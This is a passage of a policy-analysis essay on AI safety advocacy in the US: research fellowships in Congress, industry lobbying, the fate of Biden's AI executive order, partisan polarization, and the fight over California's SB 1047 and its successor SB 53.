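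Horizon answered that it does not "take or advance particular policy positions." It told the Washington Examiner that its fellows and donors hold a wide range of political views and that host offices direct the fellows' work. It also says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments and against burdensome regulation. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest, whatever the fellows believed.

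The practice is decades old. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, the country's largest general scientific society, has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. One of Open Philanthropy's first 15 fellows had already held one of the association's fellowships at the National Science Foundation. Lazzaro and the Examiner trace the legal basis for outside salaries to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Politico reported in December 2023 that the technology companies Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, among others, were also helping to pay for the association's AI fellows in Senate offices.

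This is a good defense against the claim that the AI safety network invented something sinister, but a weaker one against Stretton's objection. That objection also applies to the companies' fellows, and more strongly, because the companies stood to make or lose money on the rules. A general scientific society that places people from dozens of fields also has less of an agenda than a donor with a particular fear about AI.

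Horizon's defense is awkward for anyone who sees the fellowships as a strategy for AI safety. If fellows disagree among themselves and their hosts decide what they do, donors can't count on getting any particular policy. They have paid to put more people who understand AI into government, and must hope that those people will worry about it.

The suspicion continued after the original articles. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* describes a New York Post story as deceptive even by the Post's standards. The story was about a donor network, centered on Coefficient Giving, that had supposedly spent $5.9 billion.

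### Companies had more experts and more access

Expertise might have been the wrong thing to compete on even if nobody had minded the fellows. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Voters paid little attention to these rules, and corporate managers generally got the ones they wanted, whichever party was in power. The managers knew more about the subject than politicians did, had lobbyists, and sat in the informal working groups that did much of the rule-writing. They had much less control over the politics of executive pay, which makes voters angry. Culpepper concluded that business is most powerful on issues the public pays little attention to.

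On that view, the AI safety groups had chosen the kind of politics in which the companies they wanted to regulate were strongest. Minkin (2025), in *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration After Spending Record Sums*, counted 65 federal lobbyists for Meta in 2024, or one for every eight members of Congress. Six technology companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Google's owner Alphabet, together employed nearly 300 lobbyists and spent $61.5 million, of which Alphabet spent $14.8 million. Amazon, which was not among the six, spent more than $10 million on lobbying in 2023 (Henshall 2024).

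The large technology companies outmatched the safety groups, but OpenAI, the best-known AI developer, was still too small a player to do so. It hired its first federal lobbyists in November 2023 and spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2024, less than a sixth of what Good Ventures had given Horizon the year before.

These totals exaggerate the imbalance on AI. The same lobbyists also worked on privacy, children's safety online and the ownership of TikTok, and Henshall notes that nobody knows how much of the money went to AI. The number of organizations lobbying on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023, so the fellows reached Congress just before most of these organizations did. In early 2023, one knowledgeable person in the right senator's office may have had more influence than a dozen lobbyists asking for a meeting, but that advantage was bound to shrink as companies hired more people. By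 the first quarter of 2026, Meta had 86 lobbyists and Alphabet 88, according to Fortune (2026).

The companies, like the safety groups, offered Congress expertise. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* describes a campaign to educate lawmakers from the industry's point of view. Lawmakers and lobbyists called it successful and pointed to the lack of progress on any bill to regulate AI. The companies had an easier task than the safety groups because they mostly needed Congress to do nothing, and Congress rarely passes anything. Henshall found that many of them told the public they would cooperate with regulation, then asked for permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings; this is easier to do when few voters are watching.

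European records come closer to showing who met the people writing AI rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) examined 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Industry and trade associations had 84 of the meetings, including ten with Google, while civil society had 12 and academics or research institutes had one. Members of the European Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI, 185 of them with industry and trade associations and about a tenth with civil society. The observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and it published the report in November, before the year ended. But it counted meetings that the politicians and officials had reported themselves, and the remaining weeks probably would not have changed the Commission's seven-to-one ratio of industry to civil society meetings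 much.

Meta gave negotiators a subsidy of the kind Hall and Deardorff describe. It sent governments a 134-page document in four columns, with the positions of the three European institutions in the first three and Meta's preferred wording in the last, along with reasons for each change. A busy official could copy from it directly. An organization with five employees can't easily produce such a document, let alone keep it up to date.

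Corporate Europe Observatory credits this lobbying with results. In March 2023 the Parliament's negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. After the busiest month of lobbying that year, the Parliament moved to lighter duties for the models underneath such systems. The timing suggests influence but doesn't prove it, since some right-wing members had opposed the idea from the start. Access on this scale gave industry a large advantage, but the companies didn't get everything they wanted, and the final Act still put duties on the developers of the most capable models. ChatGPT had by then made AI much more visible than takeover law, and Culpepper would expect business to lose some of its power when an issue is more visible.

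The GAIN AI Act was a harder test of expert influence because it had expert support and powerful allies. Safety advocates and national security hawks had reason to back it, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of the final bill in December 2025. One defeat doesn't prove that expertise is useless against a determined company, but these allies were about as good as a safety group could hope for.

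Some people who do this work don't think expertise is enough by itself. Jess Whittlestone advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, she recommends making proposals that also serve officials' existing goals, such as better preparation for cyberattacks, and drafting blueprints for stricter rules that can wait until interest returns. But she also recommends trying to raise that interest, by persuading decision-makers or by making the public concerned enough to put pressure on them.

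## Biden's executive order on AI and the fear of partisan polarization

Whittlestone recommends raising public concern, but many AI safety policy groups hoped to avoid doing so in 2024. They feared it would cause a partisan split, after which every later measure would depend on who had won the last election. The executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 is a good test of this fear. It was shaped partly by private advice, including RAND's, and had no mass campaign behind it, yet Republicans promised to repeal it less than nine months later.

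### How a specialist issue becomes a party fight

People in this debate have explained the danger with a theory by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. A government, like a person, can attend to only so much at once, so most issues go to small communities of officials, experts and interest groups. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) calls these communities subsystems. Thousands of issues can advance at once this way, each through small adjustments that few outsiders notice. Congress and the president, however, take up prominent issues one or a few at a time. When an issue reaches them, newcomers join the argument, the press covers it, and policy can change a great deal within a few years.

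An issue often leaves its subsystem because its "policy image", the mix of facts and feelings people associate with it, changes. A small group of specialists controlled civilian nuclear power while Americans associated it with economic progress and technical skill. They began to lose control when opponents linked it to danger and environmental damage. Crime policy changed even faster. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings about crime all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and inflation-adjusted federal spending on crime and justice doubled between 1969 and 1972.

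The theory supports only part of the fear. Baumgartner and colleagues, who set out to explain sudden policy changes, think these changes can last because they may create institutions that outlast public interest. A supporter of AI regulation could take that as a reason to go public. For policy to swing back and forth with elections, the two parties must also take opposite sides. People worried about AI pointed to gun control and climate change as issues where this had happened.

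### Guns and climate change

According to an account told on AI safety forums, gun control was mostly a question of crime prevention, left to policymakers and experts, until the National Rifle Association's 1977 convention in Cincinnati. There the association turned from hunting, conservation and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. Guns became a matter of party identity, and some states let people carry them without a permit while others passed red-flag laws, which allow courts to take guns from people they consider dangerous.

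Voters took much longer to divide this sharply. In 2001, 24 years after Cincinnati, 61 percent of Democrats and 44 percent of Republicans wanted stricter gun laws, according to Gallup. Support has since risen 27 points among Democrats and fallen 18 among Republicans, widening the gap from 17 points to 62. In a table of party differences published by Washington University in St. Louis, only abortion divides the parties more, by one point.

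Even a gap that size doesn't rule out all agreement between the parties. Most voters in both parties still want to keep guns from people under restraining orders for domestic violence, and under Biden, Congress passed a gun law with votes from both parties. How much polarization would hurt AI safety therefore depends on how much regulation AI safety needs. A divided Congress might still require safety tests and incident reports, so people who would be satisfied with those measures have much less to fear from polarization than people who think survival requires a halt to AI development.

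Climate change worried people in the field because better evidence had not prevented a partisan split. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post written after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had alarmed some of its users, says that as experts came to agree that humans were causing climate change, half of the public became more skeptical. The post draws on research by the political scientist Deborah Guber, but the writer adds their own explanation, that people find it easier to believe what those around them believe. The writer thought views on AI risk were still weak and did not follow party lines, so researchers had time to persuade people if they were humble and stopped treating their listeners as idiots.

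Others in the field put more blame on industry for making climate change partisan. Limits on carbon threatened particular companies, which had the money to present climate change as a left-wing cause. Activists then helped them by taking up many other left-wing causes. If this is right, a careful tone offers AI safety groups limited protection, because AI companies also stand to lose from regulation.

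In both cases, organizations that opposed regulation, such as the National Rifle Association and the oil companies, did much to turn the issue into a party conflict. Loud advocates may speed up polarization, but staying quiet wouldn't have stopped these organizations.

### Secret Congress and the president's name

A better argument for staying quiet came from outside the field. In mid-2021 the political newsletter Slow Boring argued that Congress passes many bipartisan bills because few people are watching, and called this side of lawmaking Secret Congress. Members who vote for the other party's famous bill help that party's president look successful, and their primary voters may punish them for it, but hardly anyone loses a primary over an obscure bill.

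The examples from Obama's last two years include a rewrite of federal school policy, $305 billion for infrastructure and a ban on plastic microbeads in beauty products. In late 2020, under Trump, Congress put $35 billion into clean energy research and cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Republicans could vote for this because nobody presented it as a climate bill. Slow Boring advised educating congressional staff and giving interested members free help, "not launching a hashtag campaign or building a mass membership group." The AI fellows and think tanks were taking almost exactly this approach.

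But quiet bills may pass easily because few people object to them, and that lack of objection may also be why they stay quiet. AI regulation had well-paid opponents who would notice even a quiet bill. Some prominent bills also pass with votes from both parties. The Dreier Roundtable, a public affairs program at Claremont McKenna College, reproduced the journalist David Leonhardt's list of such laws from Biden's presidency. It includes laws on infrastructure, semiconductor chips, same-sex marriage and the sale of TikTok.

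The political scientist Frances Lee identified a narrower cause of conflict, the president's involvement. In *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), she studied Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that the parties were farther apart on items from the president's agenda, even after accounting for the subject of each issue. Her explanation is that a president's success helps the president's party and may hurt the other one, whatever the merits of the bill.

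Mother Jones (2010) reports Lee's figures for issues on which the parties had no clear ideological positions. Of these, 39 percent ended in party-line votes, but the share rose to 56 percent when the president took a position. Even then, 44 percent avoided a party-line vote. Lee studied votes on bills, and an executive order needs no vote. But if a president's support for a bill has this effect, being the sole author of a policy could easily have a larger one.

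### From signature to repeal

The reporting duty that Levin valued in Biden's order covered developers' safety test results and was based on the Defense Production Act. By July 2024, according to Defense One (2024), the order had also led to guidance on agencies' use of AI in areas such as government benefits, and to a rule applying bans on discrimination to AI in health programs.

Trade groups and some think tanks attacked Biden's executive order from the start as a threat to innovation. In December 2023, TIME reported, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz criticized attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D". FLOPs are a computer's arithmetic operations, and the order used a count of them to decide which models were powerful enough that developers had to report them. Horowitz said his firm would support candidates who agreed with it and oppose those who wanted to "kill America's advanced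 technological future."

Trump was already campaigning against the order, and had begun signaling soon after Biden signed it that he would cancel it, according to Fortune (2024). The Republican National Committee's executive committee put the promise into the party platform on 8 July 2024, and convention delegates adopted the platform a week later, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. Republicans called the order "dangerous" in the platform and said it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology." They wanted AI development based on free speech and "Human Flourishing" instead.

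Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. He signed a replacement later that week. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that agencies had by then frozen their work on Biden's AI policies. He described the new order as a placeholder until the administration had a full strategy.

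The immediate loss may have been smaller than it sounds. As TIME noted before the election, most leading AI companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to share safety testing information with governments. That promise was voluntary, though, so the companies could abandon it without breaking the law.

### Content, sponsor or publicity

Republicans objected to the order's contents. In Timothy B. Lee's *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era*, a podcast recorded in December 2024, the policy researcher Dean Ball said the Biden administration had stretched the term "AI safety" to include rules against discrimination, which Republicans saw as "woke". Askonas, a politics professor well connected among Washington conservatives, agreed. He also accused the administration of centralizing control of AI and using safety as a reason to police misinformation, though his warning about "social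 control" went well beyond a requirement to report test results. Both men opposed much of what the AI safety movement wanted, but they were well placed to know how the order looked to Republicans.

A safety group that cared only about the test results had therefore tied them to policies it may not have asked for. Removing everything on discrimination would have eliminated one reason for repeal, but it would not have satisfied Horowitz, whose complaint about FLOPs was about the safety rules themselves. He also had allies in the campaign. Trump said in June 2024 that the "tech guys" in California had given him $12 million.

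Other critics objected to how Biden had acted, and would have objected to a narrower order too. In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market think tank, called the platform's promise an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to make AI law on his own. Conservatives also said that Biden had abused the Defense Production Act.

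Ball said that if a Republican administration had been in office when ChatGPT came out, it would probably have listened to people worried about extinction as much as Biden's did. If so, the issue became tied to the Democrats partly because of timing, and the advisers had little choice about which president to advise. Frances Lee's results suggest that Democrats in Congress might have become the skeptics under a Republican president.

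However, a policy can survive a change of president if it serves an aim both parties share, such as staying ahead of China. The government began restricting China's access to advanced technology in Trump's first term, and Biden later tightened the controls on AI chips. Some parts of the AI order appealed to both parties and others mainly to one, but Trump could revoke the whole order with one signature.

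If publicity means organized pressure from the public, it explains the least, because there was hardly any. But Baumgartner and colleagues count the presidency among the institutions where prominent issues are fought over, so advisers who quietly persuaded the White House helped move AI out of the policy subsystem they worked in.

One order can't show how much each cause mattered. Biden's sponsorship and his use of an executive order best explain how quickly the policy disappeared, while its content helps explain why Republicans cared enough to promise its repeal in their platform. The groups had avoided a public fight, but that didn't protect a measure issued by a Democratic president.

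### Green-Lowe's remedies and the objections to them

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, argued on LessWrong that the field should spend far more on lobbying and less on research. He considered polarization a real danger, especially for people from places like Berkeley, where Kamala Harris won about 90 percent of the vote. But he thought an average of four hours' training per person would deal with most of it. Advocates could learn, for example, not to compare AI to global warming or COVID at work. He also advised groups to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, check that the open letters they signed insulted neither party, and hire both Republicans and Democrats, so that a colleague from the relevant party could check whether a draft sounded neutral.

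One commenter replied that Republicans had been fairly neutral on AI safety until the Biden administration adopted some of the technocratic proposals that advocates had offered to the people in power. The commenter thought that this, rather than bad manners, had been enough to turn Republicans against the cause. Green-Lowe answered that advocates had been careless to push for an order that only one party supported, and that they should first have found some Republicans willing to endorse their proposals publicly.

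The commenter then gave the main argument for the order, that many people expected Congress to do nothing significant for some time. If dangerous AI might arrive soon, waiting for two parties to agree could mean getting nothing. Green-Lowe wrote that advocates, however worried, must accept a refusal from legislators, because going around them "will quickly and predictably backfire." He also thought the order achieved too little to justify the risk, since a company could have reported that its model seemed dangerous and released it anyway. Real protection would have required further measures, which he thought unilateral action had made harder to pass.

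In the commenter's view, having to report bad test results gives a company a strong reason to fix them. The order had also drawn attention to safety tests and made it easier to discuss regulating how companies train models, as well as how they release them. Levin had similarly defended the reporting requirement as a first step.

Research supports Green-Lowe's advice on how to pass laws. Frances Lee and James Curry studied 254 policy priorities of congressional majority parties over 30 years. According to Maryland Today, those parties achieved only ten, or 4 percent, without support from members of the minority and its top leaders. An AI bill that only Democrats supported would have had poor prospects even with a Democratic majority.

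But support from both parties is hard to get. Congress had more than 80 AI bills before it in July 2024, and TIME wrote that any of them was unlikely to become law soon. Green-Lowe wasn't especially hopeful either. His group urged Congress to act at once but mainly wanted to have a bill ready for a crisis. So the realistic alternative to the order in 2023 was probably a draft bill held in reserve for a crisis.

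How much harm the order did depends on whether it permanently turned Republicans against AI safety. Another participant thought Republicans' opposition to whatever Biden had supported was real but weak, and cited their interest in protecting AI whistleblowers as evidence. Green-Lowe largely agreed. He said the Republican staffers he had met, even in 2025, were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear the Trump administration's official position. If the opposition was that weak, it may not have made later laws much harder to pass, which weakens his case against the order.

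His remedies also address different problems. Training and mixed staff can make a group more welcome in Republican offices, but they would not have changed the order's association with Biden. Recruiting sponsors from both parties addresses that problem directly, but it gives each party a veto. A Republican sponsor isn't enough to overcome a determined company's opposition, either, as Banks learned when Congress dropped his GAIN AI Act.

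Some people in the field doubt that efforts to avoid polarization can work for long. A forum commenter predicted in 2026 that AI safety would be a partisan issue by 2028 whatever its advocates did, because more people would care about AI. The commenter wanted to delay this and use Secret Congress to pass bills in the meantime. Others thought trying to please both parties had been a mistake from the start, arguing that people on the left already distrusted the AI companies and could have been allies. An alliance with one party would have made polarization more likely, but it would also have given AI safety a party with a reason to fight for it, which it lacked in January 2025.

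### Voters and party leaders

In 2024 Republican and Democratic voters were much closer on AI than their leaders were. Large majorities in both parties backed the proposals in the University of Maryland's survey that February. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors stricter rules, polled Americans in late June, about two weeks before Republicans promised to repeal the order. It asked them to choose between a "careful controlled approach" to AI and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. According to TIME, 75 percent of voters in each party chose the careful approach. Voters in the two parties were 62 points apart on guns at about that time, and 36 points apart on whether immigration should stay at its current level.

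The wording probably raised the totals, since "careful" and "controlled" are attractive words, but it doesn't easily explain why the two parties gave the same answer. A bigger limitation is that the question asked about a general approach and named no politician. Republicans might have answered differently if the question had mentioned Biden's order.

The party platforms disagreed on AI regulation. Democrats called for regulation to catch up with innovation, according to GZERO Media, while Republicans promised to repeal the main existing rules. The two sides sounded alike on China, and Harris told the Democratic convention that America would win the competition over AI.

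Republican politicians also disagreed among themselves. Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn were worried about AI, and in 2024 Trump called it scary and dangerous. Askonas told Timothy Lee that a senior Republican policymaker would rank China, censorship and the economic effects of AI above "AI safety". In Askonas's experience, extinction risk did not persuade people in Washington to act, and Republican lawmakers responded far more to child safety and regret over social media. He also saw room for government-backed research into controlling AI systems, once someone had separated it from what he considered the political version of AI safety.

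Both surveys were done before Trump repealed Biden's order, so they can't show whether Republican voters later moved toward his position. Republican and Democratic voters still differed only modestly on guns a generation after the NRA's 1977 convention in Cincinnati. If opinion on AI moved as slowly, Republican members of Congress who backed safety rules in 2025 risked more opposition from Trump than from voters.

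## California's SB 1047: a safety bill fought in public

Republicans turned against Biden's executive order even though hardly anyone had campaigned for it in public. The main exception to the low-profile strategy in 2024 was SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that three organizations sponsored and campaigned for openly. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

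The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, as well as versions of those models that someone had spent more than $10 million adapting. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with tests for "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included equally severe harm from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They would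 also have had to publish a redacted protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could have sued them. The bill also protected whistleblowers.

### The campaign for the bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which in California makes him the bill's author. Its sponsors, the state's term for outside organizations that formally back a bill, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on incomes and corporate power. Only the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was a typical AI safety policy group.

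The sponsors' press release on the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), listed the bill's supporters. They included more than 70 academic researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, and more than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, several other unions and the National Organization for Women also supported the bill. The actors Mark Ruffalo and Sean Astin were available for interviews. Over 7,000 people signed a petition, and over 4,000 called the governor's office in September.

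The campaign had an impressive list of allies for a technical bill, but relatively few people called. California had about 22 million registered voters, so roughly one in 5,500 called, assuming all the callers were Californians. Most of the campaign's strength came from well-known people and existing organizations, whose members had joined for other reasons. An actors' union can help an AI safety bill, but its members are unlikely to choose a governor because of one.

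Supporters mostly emphasized concrete harms. In the release, they cited attacks on the power grid, biological weapons and disruption of the financial system, and never used the word "extinction". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later criticized the bill for understating the danger.

This restraint did not stop opponents from calling the dangers speculative. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, complained that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected existing problems such as misinformation and discrimination. Her objection suggests that avoiding talk of extinction offers only limited protection, because a biological attack that nobody has yet carried out with AI is also hypothetical, however soberly supporters describe preventing it. Opponents also knew that the Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement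 a year earlier, so its sister organization could hardly have claimed to have no view on extinction.

### Opponents and amendments

National figures both praised and criticized the bill (Ghaffary, 2024), and the split was unusual. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump in July, supported it, while Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House, called it well-intentioned but ill-informed. Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, wrote to Newsom in August asking him to veto it if it passed.

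*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that many people in Silicon Valley, including at OpenAI, also resisted the bill. Meta, Google, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup funder Y Combinator opposed it too. The Chamber of Commerce was among the organizations urging a veto, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. OpenAI argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. Others expected the bill to drive companies out of California or discourage developers from releasing models that anyone could download and modify.

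The last worry had some basis. A developer can shut down a model on its own computers but not the copies that strangers have downloaded. The final text applied the shutdown duty only to models and copies the developer controlled, but it extended the duty of care to modified copies, so a company that gave its model away still had to consider what others might do with it. Supporters wanted this because a terrorist could also download the model.

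Wiener made many concessions. Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. An early version would have set up a state body to oversee the development of powerful models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). In August, Wiener dropped the proposed new regulatory division and the criminal penalties for lying to it. That left a smaller Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency, mainly to approve regulations. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal duty to take reasonable care, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred.

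Several of these changes responded to requests from Anthropic, which had declined to support the earlier version but then said the bill was good on balance. OpenAI and most other opponents did not change their position. The sponsors of SB 1047 therefore had to do a good deal of bargaining over legal wording as well as campaign in public.

### How the parties voted

Opposition grew as the bill came closer to becoming law. These are the main votes in FastDemocracy's history:

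| Date (2024) | Vote | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate judiciary committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate governmental organization committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate appropriations committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly judiciary committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly appropriations committee | 11 | 3 |
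| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

Early on, many Republicans didn't vote. In the May committee vote, all five Democrats voted yes and both Republicans abstained or were absent, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047*. By late August the Senate had 31 Democrats and nine Republicans, according to Open States' party breakdown of another vote. The final vote of 30 to 9 is consistent with a party-line vote with one Democrat missing, but the totals alone can't prove it was one.

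The Assembly voted 48 to 16 for the bill, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Some news reports gave different totals, such as 48 to 15 in CalMatters (2024). The *Assembly Journal* lists each member's vote without a party label, but matching the names to parties shows that 46 Democrats voted yes, seven voted no and nine did not vote. Two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted yes, nine voted no and six did not vote.

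The vote on SB 1047 therefore showed a party gap, but a smaller one than on some other bills that day, because some Republicans supported it and Democrats were divided. On a tenancy bill, 15 of the 17 Republicans voted no and none voted yes, while only one Democrat voted no. The Assembly approved a bill on deceptive AI-generated election material 59 to 8, with no Republican in favor and no Democrat against.

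The fight over SB 1047 doesn't fit the fear that a public campaign would turn AI safety into a contest between the parties. The most damaging opposition came from Democrats: Pelosi, eight members of Congress and finally the governor. Democrats controlled every branch of the state's government, and both the technology industry and its critics had allies among them. But California is a poor guide to Congress, where Republicans have enough seats to block bills. The sponsors were also generous in calling their coalition bipartisan. All four of the bill's authors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, so it would have failed Green-Lowe's test that a bill should have sponsors from both parties.

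### Why the polls disagreed

In their press release, the sponsors claimed the support of 77 percent of California voters but didn't give the poll question. The number matches a poll that David Binder Research did for the Center for AI Safety. That poll asked about a proposal to require companies to test AI models for safety risks. The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned its own poll and found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against.

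In its question, the Chamber told respondents that SB 1047 would create a new state agency to determine how companies could develop AI models, and that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following the orders of state bureaucrats. It added that some people thought such rules would push companies, investment and jobs out of California, and it included no argument for the bill.

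This was a poor description of SB 1047. The bill covered companies that spent over $100 million training one model or over $10 million adapting one, which most people would not call small startups. The claim about a new agency fit early versions of the bill better than the final one.

The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, described the bill more accurately. It told respondents that developers would have to test advanced AI for safety and would be liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Support was 59 percent in July and 70 percent in late August. But this wording has its own bias, because hardly anyone opposes appropriate precautions, and the institute did not mention what they might cost.

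The gap between 77 and 28 percent is too large to be sampling error. People who had barely heard of the bill were judging the description they had just read. Voters in the University of Maryland's national survey had been similarly open to arguments from both sides. The polls that described the bill accurately are the better guide to what Californians thought of it, though the Chamber's poll is more useful for judging how that support might change after an expensive advertising campaign. Neither kind of poll measured how many people would remember Newsom's decision at the next election.

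### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) made three main criticisms. First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous. Second, it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. Third, it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

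The first criticism was stronger than the bill's supporters tended to admit. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the bill fixed the cost threshold at $100 million, adjusted only for inflation, so the agency could not have extended the rules to a dangerous model that cost less. The second criticism leaves out part of the bill's purpose, since a thief could use a stolen model for an attack even if its developer had deployed it only to answer customers' questions.

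Wiener replied that Newsom thought the bill both didn't go far enough and went too far. He called the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and regretted that the governor's office had not raised its concerns while there was time to amend the bill. If that account is right, the sponsors had won over the legislature without finding out what the governor wanted. They might have found out through more successful private lobbying.

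Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve. This counts against the worry that officials stop listening when someone raises extreme dangers, at least when those dangers are described as weapons and cyberattacks.

Public support does not seem to have moved Newsom. His veto message mentioned neither the polls nor the callers, but did note that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He was in his second and last term as governor, so the callers could not vote him out. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the veto on the power of a wealthy technology industry. The message doesn't show whether she was right, because Newsom could have written the same thing if he sincerely shared the industry's concerns.

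Experts also disagreed about the bill, so Newsom could choose which ones to believe. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, opposed it. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that Li and other experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. He also pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was preparing guidance on national security risks. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the institute's name.

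### Whether an early defeat does harm

California is rich, Democratic and comfortable with regulation. Anton Leicht argued that if even its governor won't sign a fairly modest safety bill, policymakers elsewhere may conclude that the case for such laws isn't very strong. A badly timed campaign might also organize opponents who would otherwise have stayed passive, and they would then be ready for the next bill.

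Green-Lowe answered that waiting would not have avoided the opposition. A serious bill takes months to pass through committees and floor votes, so every affected company has time to notice it, and a public relations firm can prepare a campaign in a few weeks. The largest companies already employ lobbyists for other purposes. Green-Lowe thought the same opponents would have spoken up if the bill had been introduced a year or two later, though the timing of their response may make it look as if the bill created them.

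He also saw risks in staying silent. People would doubt safety advocates who warned of catastrophe for years without proposing a law, and if advocates kept their warnings to themselves, people would later ask why. He accepted that inexperienced advocates might start with less controversial policies or in a less competitive place than Congress, such as a state legislature. SB 1047 had already taken the second route by starting in California's legislature.

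The voting record fits Green-Lowe's account of when opposition appears. No legislator voted against the bill in its first three committees, when it still contained some of its strictest provisions. More legislators voted against it after it had passed the Senate and had a real chance of becoming law, even as Wiener was weakening it. But this doesn't prove that the amount of opposition is fixed. Companies may fight harder against liability than against a reporting duty, so advocates can affect how much opposition they face by choosing what to ask for.

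Leicht's argument depends on what other politicians noticed. About three quarters of the California legislators who voted had supported the bill, and the governor had called for a different safety law. The defeat was therefore a weaker signal about the merits of regulation than Leicht feared, though busy officials often read only the headline, which was that a safety bill had failed. Later events in California are better evidence, because the same governor soon had to decide again.

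### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Newsom's expert group, led by Li and two colleagues, published its final report in June 2025. The report recommended that AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, and he expanded it to follow much of this advice. Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, backed the new bill too. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

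SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to explain how they applied it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn of grave dangers. The risks it covers include a model escaping its developer's control, which is the fear behind much of the extinction debate. SB 1047's supporters had addressed that fear less directly in their press release.

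The new law requires much less than SB 1047 would have. It doesn't require developers to have a yearly outside audit or be able to shut a model down, and it doesn't ban them from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation that caused serious harm could have been up to 10 percent of the computing cost of training the model. For any newly trained model the bill covered, that maximum would have been more than $10 million.

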